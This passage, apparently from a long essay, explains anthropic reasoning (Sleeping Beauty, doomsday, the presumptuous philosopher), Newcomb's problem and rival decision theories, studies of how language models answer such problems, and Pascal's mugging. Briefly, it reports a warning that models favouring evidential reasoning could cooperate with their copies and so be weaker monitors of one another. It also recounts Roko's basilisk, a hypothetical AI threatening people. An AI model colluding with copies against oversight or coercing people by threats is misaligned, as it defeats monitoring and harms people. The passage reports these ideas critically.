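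Kierland and Monton concluded that both answers are permissible, for people with different goals. In 2022 Kim replied that 1/2 fails even for someone who cares about average error. Suppose Beauty follows Lewis and gives 1/2 to Monday after heads, and 1/4 to each of the other two situations. If it is Monday, the coin has an even chance of heads, and her expected squared error, summed over the three situations, is 0.625. If it is Tuesday, her error is 0.875. If she had given 3/8 to each Monday situation and 1/4 to Tuesday, her error would have been lower on both days, at 0.594 and 0.844. If she gives 1/3 to each situation, no other credences would give a lower error on both days. But Kim judges Beauty's Monday credences by the coin's even chance on that day, and Lewis had already denied that she should be guided by that chance.

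Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. He agrees that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3. But he thinks that if she plans on Sunday how her beliefs should change overnight, the most accurate plan is to wake up with 1/2. For someone with a reliable memory, the evidence and the best plan support the same answer.

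Schwarz's plan gives 1/2 only if Beauty averages her errors instead of adding them up. He defends averaging with the case of Fred. A machine will scan and destroy Fred, then rebuild him on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two moons if it lands tails. If Fred adds up his errors, he should wake with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, people should grow steadily more confident, without any new evidence, in any theory of physics on which they keep splitting into copies. Kierland and Monton imagine a theory on which the world splits into a billion copies every second. Someone who added up errors and started with a credence of one in a trillion in this theory would be almost certain of it after two seconds.

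### Scoring by money

Betting looks like a firmer test. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) describes a known Dutch book against anyone who answers 1/2. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins slightly more than £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each waking, she accepts another that wins slightly more than £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Because her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout, she considers every bet slightly favourable. Yet she ends up about £5 poorer either way, since she loses £15 and wins about £10 if the coin lands heads, and wins about £15 but loses £10 twice if it lands tails.

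Abramowitz thinks it is a mistake to assume that Beauty should accept every bet with a positive expected value, because people who keep doing so can easily go bankrupt. He supposes that Beauty wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many runs of the experiment. At each waking she bets a fraction *b* of her wealth on tails at even odds. One run with heads and one with tails together multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)<sup>2</sup>, which is largest when *b* is 1/3. Abramowitz proves that if she accepts only bets she expects to increase her rate of growth, she is safe from Dutch books with a waking credence in heads of 1/3 but not with 1/2.

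This is good advice about betting, but it doesn't settle what she should believe. Abramowitz also shows that Beauty can work out the same plan on Sunday from a credence of 1/2, by noticing that tails means two bets. She loses money if she treats each bet as if it were the only one. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) reports a similar result for bets whose payouts add up. Among people who consider only what each choice causes, those with a credence of 1/3 always maximise their expected total, while those with 1/2 sometimes don't. But Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that someone with a credence of 1/2 generally makes the same choices as someone with 1/3 if she also takes into account that her other self will choose as she does. An observer therefore can't infer her credence from her bets.

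### Doomsday and the presumptuous philosopher

Each answer follows from a general rule that Bostrom named. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you keep each possible world's ordinary probability, then reason as if you were a random one of the observers who exist in that world. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were a random one of all the observers who might exist, so a world with twice as many observers gets twice the weight. Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 under self-sampling and 1/3 under self-indication.

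The rules also disagree about the future of humanity. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom compares two hypotheses: that 200 billion humans will ever live, and that 200 trillion will. About 60 billion people were born before you, so your place in the order of births is around the 60 billionth. Suppose you start by thinking the two totals equally likely. Under self-sampling, your chance of having exactly this place is 1 in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and 1 in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. Your birth rank is therefore a thousand times as probable on the smaller total, whose probability rises to

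1,000/1,001 = 99.9%

Even someone who began with a 1% credence in the smaller total would raise it to 91%. This is the doomsday argument, and it uses no information about wars, diseases or AI.

Self-indication cancels the shift toward the smaller total. The larger total has a thousand times as many observers, so your existence makes it a thousand times as probable as the smaller one. Your birth rank then shifts the odds back by the same factor, so each total returns to 50%.

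Bostrom's case of the presumptuous philosopher illustrates a problem with self-indication. Physicists have two theories that fit their data equally well. On one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because, by self-indication, the larger universe is already a trillion trillion times as probable. If they ran the experiment and the result favoured the smaller universe by a billion to one, the philosopher would still consider the larger one a thousand trillion times as probable. Most people think armchair reasoning could not justify such confidence.

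*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) adapts two puzzles from Bostrom which show that we cannot reject both rules and answer 50% everywhere. In the first, an experimenter tosses a coin while you are under anaesthetic in a white room. If it lands tails, she wakes you. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in an identical white room. Many people would give heads 50% on waking. The second puzzle is the same, except that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue and one is white. You wake in a white room. If heads had a probability of 50% before you saw the colour, seeing white lowers it to about 0.1%, because nearly all the copies would have seen blue. The colour is evidence in the same way as a birth rank. Anyone who gives heads 50% in the second puzzle must therefore accept thousand-to-one odds in favour of heads in the first.

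Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept the doomsday argument. They imagine a reasoner called Alice who uses everything she knows about herself, down to the name of her childhood pet. If the universe has *M* observers and each has a tiny chance *ε* of matching her exactly, the probability that such a person exists is about *εM*. The probability of then picking her at random from all *M* observers is 1/*M*. The product is *ε*, so her existence is no reason to prefer a universe with many observers to one with few, as long as it has at least one. But when Alice includes her birth rank, only one position in the order of births could be hers, however many people follow. The probability that she exists then no longer grows with the total, so the factor of 1/*M* remains and favours a smaller total.

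They also address an old objection to self-sampling, that the result depends on the reference class, the set of observers from which you imagine being picked at random. For example, Alice could count only *Homo sapiens* or the whole genus *Homo*. They reply that with the wider class she learns about both the size of our species and its share of the genus, and that the results agree when she keeps track of both. Their argument for this is still informal, and it requires a class wide enough for the question. If Alice counts only herself, she gets the presumptuous philosopher's answer. They describe the doomsday effect as mild, which is hard to accept when it raises a probability from 1% to 91% in Bostrom's example.

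The choice between self-indication and self-sampling already affects work in cosmology. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that under self-indication people should expect a universe crowded with civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. It treats this conflict as tacit support for its model, in which a destructive "infection" suppresses observers. The conflict does not arise under self-sampling.

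### Why ordinary life never separates the rules

Self-sampling and self-indication give different probabilities only when the number of observers depends on the answer to the question. Someone who wonders whether it will rain has one body and one continuous memory, so exactly one of them will be there to find out, whether or not it rains. Similarly, a forecaster who issues one forecast a day gets the same score whether the scorer counts forecasts or days. The track records that support everyday uses of probability are all like this, so they support both rules equally. The rules give different answers in the doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment, but building a track record for those cases would require observing many universes, which nobody can do.

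Coherence doesn't decide between the two rules either. Armstrong points out that Cox's theorem and the usual Dutch book arguments are compatible with both. He also doubts that intuition can help. Duplication, merging and induced amnesia played no part in human evolution, so there is no reason to expect people to have reliable instincts about them.

A computer program's operator can save it, start it on a thousand machines, or return it to an earlier state, erasing its memory of everything since. If some programs had minds, they could be in Beauty's position every day. Suppose a firm runs a digital auditor once when a company's accounts pass an automatic check and a thousand times, in identical conditions, when they fail. Half of all accounts pass. An auditor that knows all this should put the probability that the accounts in front of it passed at 1/2 under self-sampling and 1 in 1,001 under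 self-indication. After years of this, the firm's records would show that half the accounts passed and that about one auditor in a thousand was looking at accounts that had. The records would be consistent with both rules, so copying would make the choice of rule matter in practice without providing a way to test it.

### Armstrong's proposal to decide without a probability

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these cases and asks only what Beauty should do. At every waking, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the problem is to find the most she should pay for it.

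He has her make the decision on Sunday, when everyone agrees that heads and tails are equally likely, and assumes that she can commit her later selves to it. Call the price £*x*. After heads she buys one coupon and loses *x*. After tails she buys two and gains 1 − *x* on each. If she wants the largest total for some cause, or for all her selves together, her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*

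so she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about the average gain of her selves in each outcome, two coupons are worth no more to her than one, and her expected gain is

½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*

so she should pay up to £1/2. These are the prices that people with waking credences of 1/3 and 1/2 in heads would seem to accept, but Armstrong gets them from what Beauty values. If she never had a Sunday, because the experimenter created her after the toss, he argues that she should choose as if she had. How she came to face the choice makes no difference to its consequences.

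The same method explains much of what is puzzling about the larger cases. A presumptuous philosopher who cares about everyone's winnings can sensibly bet at a trillion trillion to one, since in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet. A selfish one should bet at even odds. For doomsday, Armstrong compares a coupon that pays £1 if humanity reaches the larger total with one that pays £1 on an unrelated event of equal probability. Someone who cares about average welfare prefers the unrelated coupon, because it might pay out in a small population, where £1 raises the average more. With Bostrom's totals and a probability of 50% for each event, the unrelated coupon is worth about 500 times as much to this person. Their choice comes entirely from how they value outcomes, even though it looks like a fear of extinction.

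Armstrong acknowledges that his proposal is incomplete. It gives no single answer for a selfish Beauty. She should pay up to £2/3 if she identifies with her body and up to £1/2 if she identifies with anyone who has her mind, so the price depends on whether a copy is the same person. His main results also require the copies to be identical, which guarantees that they make the same choice. Copies that differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from acting together, and he assumes a fair method of division without specifying one.

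A physicist who might be one of many copies, and who has nothing to buy, still has to judge whether a measurement supports a theory, and "it depends on how much you care about the others" is a strange answer. Aaronson makes a related complaint that people who say a copied program will simply bet however its code determines have given up on science as a way for someone to predict what they will experience next. Armstrong has also moved part of the problem into ethics, to the question of whether a person should add up or average the welfare of their own copies, which nobody has tested in ordinary life.

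### Whether minds can be copied

Aaronson considers the possibility that nobody can copy a human mind well enough for these puzzles to arise. According to a theorem of quantum mechanics, no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If the brain amplifies tiny quantum details until they affect what a person does, a scanner could not capture everything that matters without destroying the original. Exact backups would then be impossible, and so would a machine that predicts a person's every choice. Aaronson regards this as an open question for physics and neuroscience. He also warns against believing that minds can't be copied just because copying would be philosophically awkward, since the universe has never shown "any particular tendency to cater to human philosophical prejudices".

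Even if he is right about brains, programs on ordinary computers can be copied exactly, so the puzzles would remain for any digital minds that run on them. The puzzles might also remain for humans, even if they can only be copied imperfectly. Kierland and Monton describe a Beauty who wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, without knowing which colour goes with which day. If the coin lands tails, her two wakings look different, but she cannot work out the day from the colour, and her problem is unchanged. Similarly, a rough copy of a person could be just as unsure of being the original. Imperfect copying would also make Armstrong's proposal harder to use, because the copies might not all make the same choice.

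## Choosing when your choice has been predicted or copied

Armstrong's main results rely on identical copies making the same choice. Theories of choice differ on what someone who knows this should do. The disagreement began with a puzzle about prediction, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) presents the puzzle with its usual amounts. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted you would take both.

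*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two seemingly valid arguments that Nozick saw in Newcomb's problem. The first is that you should take one box, because people who do nearly always get $1 million and people who take both nearly always get $1,000. The second is that you should take both, because the million is already there or it isn't, and either way taking both gets you $1,000 more.

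Philosophers have turned each argument into a general theory. Under *evidential decision theory*, you calculate the expected value of an act from the probability of each outcome given that you choose that act. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p*, and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). One box is better when

2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000

which means whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

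Under *causal decision theory*, you count only what your act would bring about. Your choice cannot change what is in the box, so your credence *q* that it holds the million is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever *q* is and however accurate the predictor is. The philosopher David Lewis, who held this view, accused evidential theorists of "managing the news", meaning that they choose the act they would be happiest to hear about instead of the one that does the most good. *EDT and the Ostrich* agrees with the charge but denies that Newcomb's problem proves it.

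### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a report on an experiment with a language model, uses these payoffs:

| Your payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
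| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of you in identical circumstances. A causal theorist still defects, because your choice has no effect on your copy's and defecting gains you one point whatever your copy does. An evidential theorist cooperates, because the two of you will choose alike and you each get 1 if you both cooperate but 0 if you both defect. If the copy is imperfect and matches your choice with probability *r*, the evidential theorist expects 2*r* − 1 points from cooperating and 2(1 − *r*) from defecting, and so cooperates when *r* is above 75%.

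Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed a third view, *functional decision theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and ask which output would have the best results given that everything computing the function will produce it. Two calculators working on the same sum show the same answer although neither affects the other. Similarly, your copy's choice matches yours because the same function produces both. The theory therefore implies that you should cooperate with an exact copy, and that you should take one box if the predictor works by modelling how you reason.

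The functional theory disagrees with a simple version of the evidential theory in the "smoking lesion" problem, which *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that one gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Smoking would then be evidence that you have the gene, so the simple evidential theory implies that you should abstain even if you would enjoy smoking. The causal and functional theories imply that you should smoke, because abstaining would not change your genes. Many evidential theorists agree that you should smoke. They argue that the gene works by making people want to smoke, so once you have noticed that you want to, smoking gives you no further evidence that you have the gene.

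To compare two outputs, functional decision theory requires you to imagine the function returning an answer that it does not in fact return. This is like asking what else would be true if 7 × 8 were 54, and the theory's defenders have no generally accepted method for answering such questions.

### Why ordinary choices fit all three theories

The theories can disagree only when your choice is evidence about something it doesn't cause, and you couldn't have got that evidence from what you already knew. Carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain, and once you've seen the forecast, it isn't further evidence of rain, so every theory uses the same probability of rain whether or not you carry one. Studying for an exam is evidence that you will pass mainly because it helps you pass, and every theory counts that effect.

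Voting may be an example. The philosopher John Leslie suggested that people vote partly because they think "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?" But voters can also look at opinion polls and past turnout. Oesterheld points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that people usually have other evidence like this about how others will behave, which makes the evidence from their own decision less important. The long record of people choosing well therefore supports the three theories about equally.

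### Who ends up richer

One-boxers ask causal theorists, "If you are so rational, why aren't you rich?" Suppose 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 each |
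| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards irrational people. On their view, two-boxers were offered less money but made the better choice. Whether the box was full or empty, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same box.

Both sides calculate correctly, but they hold different things fixed. The causal theorist holds the contents of the box fixed, much as a fair comparison of two hospitals holds fixed how ill the patients were on arrival. A hospital that takes the sickest patients can have the higher death rate and still be the better place for any given patient. The one-boxer holds the predictor's method fixed and lets the contents vary with the choice, because the contents, unlike a patient's illness on arrival, depend on how the chooser reasons.

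No experiment can show which comparison is right. If people choose freely, the one-boxers will get richer. If each person must instead follow a coin toss that the predictor cannot foresee, those assigned to take both boxes will be about $1,000 richer on average. Everyone already expects both results. Yudkowsky, quoted by Oesterheld, calls the evidential and causal theories, and his own earlier alternative to them, "eternally unfalsifiable". These theories disagree about what would have happened if a person had made the other choice.

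There is more agreement about what to do before the prediction is made. If you could turn yourself into a committed one-boxer before the predictor examined you, a causal theorist would tell you to do it, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. So the wealth a habit brings is a good test of whether to acquire it in advance. The causal theorist denies only that a good habit makes every act that follows from it rational.

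If we take the test seriously, it also counts against the evidential theory. In one variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Once you see the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so on the evidential theory you should take both. But people who would take both rarely see a million. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that supporters of the functional theory consider leaving the $1,000 rational because one-boxers do better in this variant. Many philosophers find it absurd to leave money that you can see and could safely take.

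Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer devised a harder case for causal theorists in 2021. A seller who predicts buyers with 75% accuracy offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in every box that she predicted you would not buy. She can't have predicted that you would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. The probabilities you assign to each box containing $3 must then add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2. On the causal theory, that box is worth at least $1.50 and you should buy it. But the box a buyer chooses contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so buyers lose 25 cents on average.

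The complaint that the predictor rewards irrationality is weaker here. A two-boxer who finds an empty box can say that the million was never available, but this buyer could have kept the dollar. The argument about wealth is still unsettled. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites both Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* and an earlier paper, *Newcomb's problem: the causalists get rich*.

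### Human predictors and laboratory games

For evidential theory to recommend one box, the predictor's accuracy must exceed 50.05% given everything you already know about yourself. A friend who guesses right 55% of the time may not meet that condition, even though the evidential calculation using that figure gives $550,000 for one box and $451,000 for both. Suppose she guesses that philosophers take both boxes and that everyone else takes one. You know whether you are a philosopher, so you can work out her guess, and you learn nothing more about it from your choice. Then even an evidential theorist takes both boxes. The theories recommend different choices only if the predictor picks up something about your reasoning that you can't find out before you choose.

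Laboratory games come closer to the dilemma with a copy. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked 20 friends and colleagues by letter to cooperate or defect without consulting one another. In Oesterheld's simplified version of the payoffs, cooperating adds $2 to everyone else's winnings and defecting adds $5 to your own, so each person gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Hofstadter hoped they would see that equally rational people would reach the same answer, an idea he called superrationality. Fourteen defected, and some of the six who cooperated had other reasons, such as not wanting a magazine to record them as defectors.

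The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky got a more suggestive result in 1992. People defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84% when they knew that the other player had cooperated. When they did not know, they defected only 63% of the time. Evidential reasoning would produce this pattern, because your choice is evidence about the other player's choice only while you don't know what they chose. Generosity explains it badly, because generous people should cooperate most when they know that the other player has cooperated. The usual explanation is that the players were confused. Whichever explanation is right, the result doesn't show how people should choose.

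Intuitions about Newcomb's problem don't help either, because people don't share them. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* cites a 2020 survey in which about 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes, more than chose one. In larger surveys, the public splits almost evenly. Nozick found that almost everyone he asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on what it was, and many thought the other side was being silly.

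### Asking language models

Researchers have recently put the same problems to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The best-known early study is *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, by Oesterheld and colleagues (2024). According to Epoch AI, the question set, now called DTBench, contains 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about the model's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box. The 2024 study found that models better at working out what each theory implies were also more likely to give answers that favour the evidential theory.

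Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. The models also agreed more with the evidential theory when they used more computing power on each answer. The scores are rough, however. Cooper, who co-wrote the 2024 study, notes that some attitude questions ask whether a particular argument for a theory is good, and someone can reject a bad argument for a theory they accept.

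*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test in early 2026 in which seven leading models all took one box. The tester then asked whether they would change their answer if the million became $1,001. On the evidential theory, taking one box is then better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Grok both assumed 99% accuracy and calculated that taking one box was worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010. DeepSeek switched to two boxes, but Grok did not. Grok's answer looks more like a mistake than a sign of being more principled, as the tester suggests, because at 99% accuracy neither the evidential nor the causal theory supports it.

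In a more careful experiment, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Each model was told that the other player's decision-making was similar to its own by a stated percentage, which ranged from 0% to 100%, and each condition was repeated ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, and never at 100%.

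Kundu and colleagues compared this with a simple rule that treats the percentage as the chance, *b*, that the other player would switch along with you. If both players start by defecting and you switch to cooperating, you get 2 with probability *b* and 0 otherwise. If *b* is above 50%, that is better on average than the 1 you already had. When they raised the benefit of cooperation so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, three of the models they retested began cooperating at much lower similarity, as the rule predicts.

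Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also made plain errors. They still cooperated at high similarity scores when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses. Matching coin tosses give neither player any evidence about the other's decision, so no theory gives them a reason to cooperate. Experiments can therefore show that a model reasons badly where the theories agree, but they don't show which theory is right when the theories disagree.

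Answers from the most capable models are weak evidence for the evidential theory. The questions that measure capability test whether a model can work out what each theory implies, which a competent supporter of any theory can do. Seven matching answers are also not independent, since the models learned from much of the same text, including online discussions in which one-boxing is popular.

The experiment with the language model Kimi K2.6 shows that training can easily change a model's answers about decision theory. The experimenters had copies of Kimi play the prisoner's dilemma in the table above, scored each run against other runs from the same group, and reinforced the runs that scored above the group's average. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from evidential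 to causal and 2 changed the other way.

The scoring method explains the change. Whatever the other runs do, a run scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, so training reinforces defection until every run defects and scores 0. If the experimenters had compared whole groups instead, a group of cooperators would have beaten a group of defectors 1 to 0, and training would have reinforced cooperation. A developer choosing a scoring method has to choose what to hold fixed, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

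### Agents that really are copies

Nozick's predictor was imaginary, but anyone can now build one for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. You run the program once in secret, see how many boxes it takes, fill the opaque box accordingly, and run it again. It is just as easy to have a program face the dilemma with a copy of itself. Kundu and colleagues point out that two sides in a negotiation may already be using the same language model.

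Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without similarity scores. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, and FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that each will find the proof it needs. Neither CliqueBot nor FairBot will cooperate with a program that defects against it, provided that the logic FairBot uses proves only true statements about what programs do. Researchers have since checked such proofs by computer.

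Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies need not match. Suppose each copy of a model cooperates with probability *c*. With the payoffs in the table above, a copy's average score is

*c*<sup>2</sup> − *c*(1 − *c*) + 2*c*(1 − *c*) = *c*

which is highest when the copies always cooperate. A developer who controls *c* and wants a high score should set it to 1, and all three theories support this, because the developer's choice causes what both copies do. But suppose the model knows that *c* is 0.7. Its choice on one run then tells it nothing about the other run, which will cooperate 70% of the time regardless, so even an evidential theorist in its place would defect.

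The developer's decision is thus an ordinary one, like a commitment that Beauty makes on Sunday. But this does not help when nobody controls both sides. If two rival firms use the same model with different instructions, each can change only its own agent, and the firms themselves face a prisoner's dilemma.

Copies also have trouble when they need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of one model tend to do well in games that reward matching choices and badly in games that require different ones, because they keep picking the same option. Even when copies can cooperate, people might not want them to. Anthropic warns that models inclined towards the evidential theory could be harder to use as monitors of one another.

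### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a user called Roko combined several of these ideas in a post on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Suppose a future superintelligent AI wants to do as much good as possible, and so wants to have come into existence sooner. Roko suggested that it might punish people who had known about the dangers of advanced technology but had not given all their spare money to reduce them. People who foresaw the punishment would then give more. The threat would have to influence people before the AI existed, so the argument required a theory like Yudkowsky's, in which an agent's policy can matter because other people predict it. It also required a forecast about superintelligence and a moral theory that permits torture for a good enough result. Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years,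 which helped to spread the false impression that most of the forum's users believed the argument.

In fact they broadly rejected Roko's argument. Many replied that once the AI existed, punishing people for the past would use up resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this reply relies on causal reasoning, so it doesn't answer someone who rejects causal decision theory, but his other objections do. An agent that cooperates with its copies can still refuse to give in to threats, and then nobody has a reason to threaten it. He also argued that nobody alive knows enough about a future AI's reasoning to tell whether it would carry out its threat. If people can't tell, the AI can benefit from their fear without punishing anyone. And he thought that an AI acting on humanity's considered values would not torture people. So a reader can reject Roko's argument without first deciding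 how to choose in Newcomb's problem.

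## Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use, but they all compare options by expected value. A simple reason to use this rule for everyday bets is that people who use it many times nearly always come out ahead. This reason does not apply when success is so improbable that nobody could repeat the bet often enough to expect a win.

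### The long run

The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, so its expected value is 10 lives. A single donation to B will probably save nobody, but the comparison changes as independent donations accumulate:

| Donations | Lives saved if all go to A | Expected lives saved if all go to B | Chance that B saves more than A |
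|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99.95% |

The law of large numbers explains the pattern. As independent bets accumulate, the average result per bet becomes almost certain to lie close to the expected value. Charity B's expected value is 10 lives per donation, and the average typically differs from that by about 10 lives after a hundred donations, but by only about 1 after ten thousand. The bets don't have to be identical, so an insurer can rely on the law while covering both careful and careless drivers.

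However, the wins and losses have to add together, and a single loss must not end the game. Suppose a gambler repeatedly bets everything she owns, at even odds, on a coin flip she has a 51% chance of winning. Each bet raises her expected wealth by 2%. After 20 bets, her expected wealth has risen by almost half, but the chance that she has any money left is about 1 in 700,000. A species that gambles with its own survival is in the same position, because it cannot make up for a loss with later wins.

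There also have to be enough bets. Kosonen's Charity Z has a 10<sup>−26</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>27</sup> lives, so its expected value is 10 lives, the same as B's. After 10<sup>20</sup> donations, the chance that it has ever saved anyone is

10<sup>20</sup> × 10<sup>−26</sup> = 10<sup>−6</sup>

or one in a million. At one donation a second, that many donations would take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. The same donations to Charity A would have saved 10<sup>20</sup> people. The donors could not even tell whether Z was a fraud, since an honest Charity Z would produce nothing but failures 99.9999% of the time.

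In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) points out that long-run reasoning, which favours whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, can even count against maximising expected value. She imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads brings an enormous number of happy planets. The chance of getting heads even once in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex, a number with 10<sup>100</sup> zeros, but the prize is so large that accepting has the higher expected value. Pascal accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years, so a policy of refusing was overwhelmingly likely to turn out better.

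Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not depend on a long run, but it doesn't justify choosing Charity Z either, because its measure of goodness need not count the last of 10<sup>27</sup> lives as much as the first.

### Pascal's mugging and the devil's offers

The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Yudkowsky and others. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises to use magic to give you 10<sup>18</sup> happy days in the Seventh Dimension. If the money is worth one happy day to you, paying has the higher expected value unless your credence in the promise is below 10<sup>−18</sup>. If your credence is lower, the stranger can promise more happy days.

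Philosophers use the word *fanaticism* for the view that, for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some greater good such that having that chance of it is better than the sure good. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be is committed to this view. If the sure good has value *u* and the probability is *p*, any prize worth more than *u*/*p* is enough.

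Most people would refuse to pay the mugger, but always refusing such offers also creates problems. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose case Kosonen retells, imagine that you have one year left to live. The devil offers you ten happy years instead, with a probability of 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and continues in the same way.

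| Trades accepted | Chance of getting the years | Years of happy life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10<sup>1,000</sup> |
| 10,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 10<sup>10,000</sup> |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 10<sup>50,000</sup> |

Every trade looks attractive, since you give up a thousandth of your chance for a life ten times as long. But after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die immediately. If you stop earlier, the devil can offer a life a million times as long for the next thousandth. To avoid fanaticism, you must eventually reach a point where no prize, however large, would make up for that small loss. The only other way to avoid it is to deny that preferences are transitive, so that each offer could be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

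Another argument for fanaticism does not need a chain. Suppose you can save one life for certain or take a 2% chance of saving 99. On another planet, which you cannot affect, doctors have a 2% chance of saving nobody and a 1% chance each of saving 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 98 people. Your gamble succeeds exactly when they save nobody. Whichever option you choose, each total from 1 to 99 lives saved across the two planets has a probability of at least 1%. The remaining 1% goes to a total of 1 if you take the certain option and 99 if you gamble. The gamble is therefore better for the two planets together. If events that you cannot affect should make no difference to your choice, it is also better on its own. The same construction works for any probability, however small, as long as the prize is large enough.

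Fanatics cannot safely rely on these arguments, because their view conflicts with other rules of coherence. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and awards 2<sup>*n*</sup> years of happy life, where *n* is the number of tosses. Each possible value of *n* adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds a ticket for a slightly better game that awards one extra year in every case. Whatever she wins, once she learns her prize she will prefer a fresh ticket for the ordinary game and will pay $100 to swap. She foresees this and pays $50 in advance to stop anyone from offering her the swap. She could have kept her ticket without paying by declining both offers. Coherence arguments normally treat such a loss as a sign of irrationality, so they give no clear support to either side.

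### Ways to refuse the mugger

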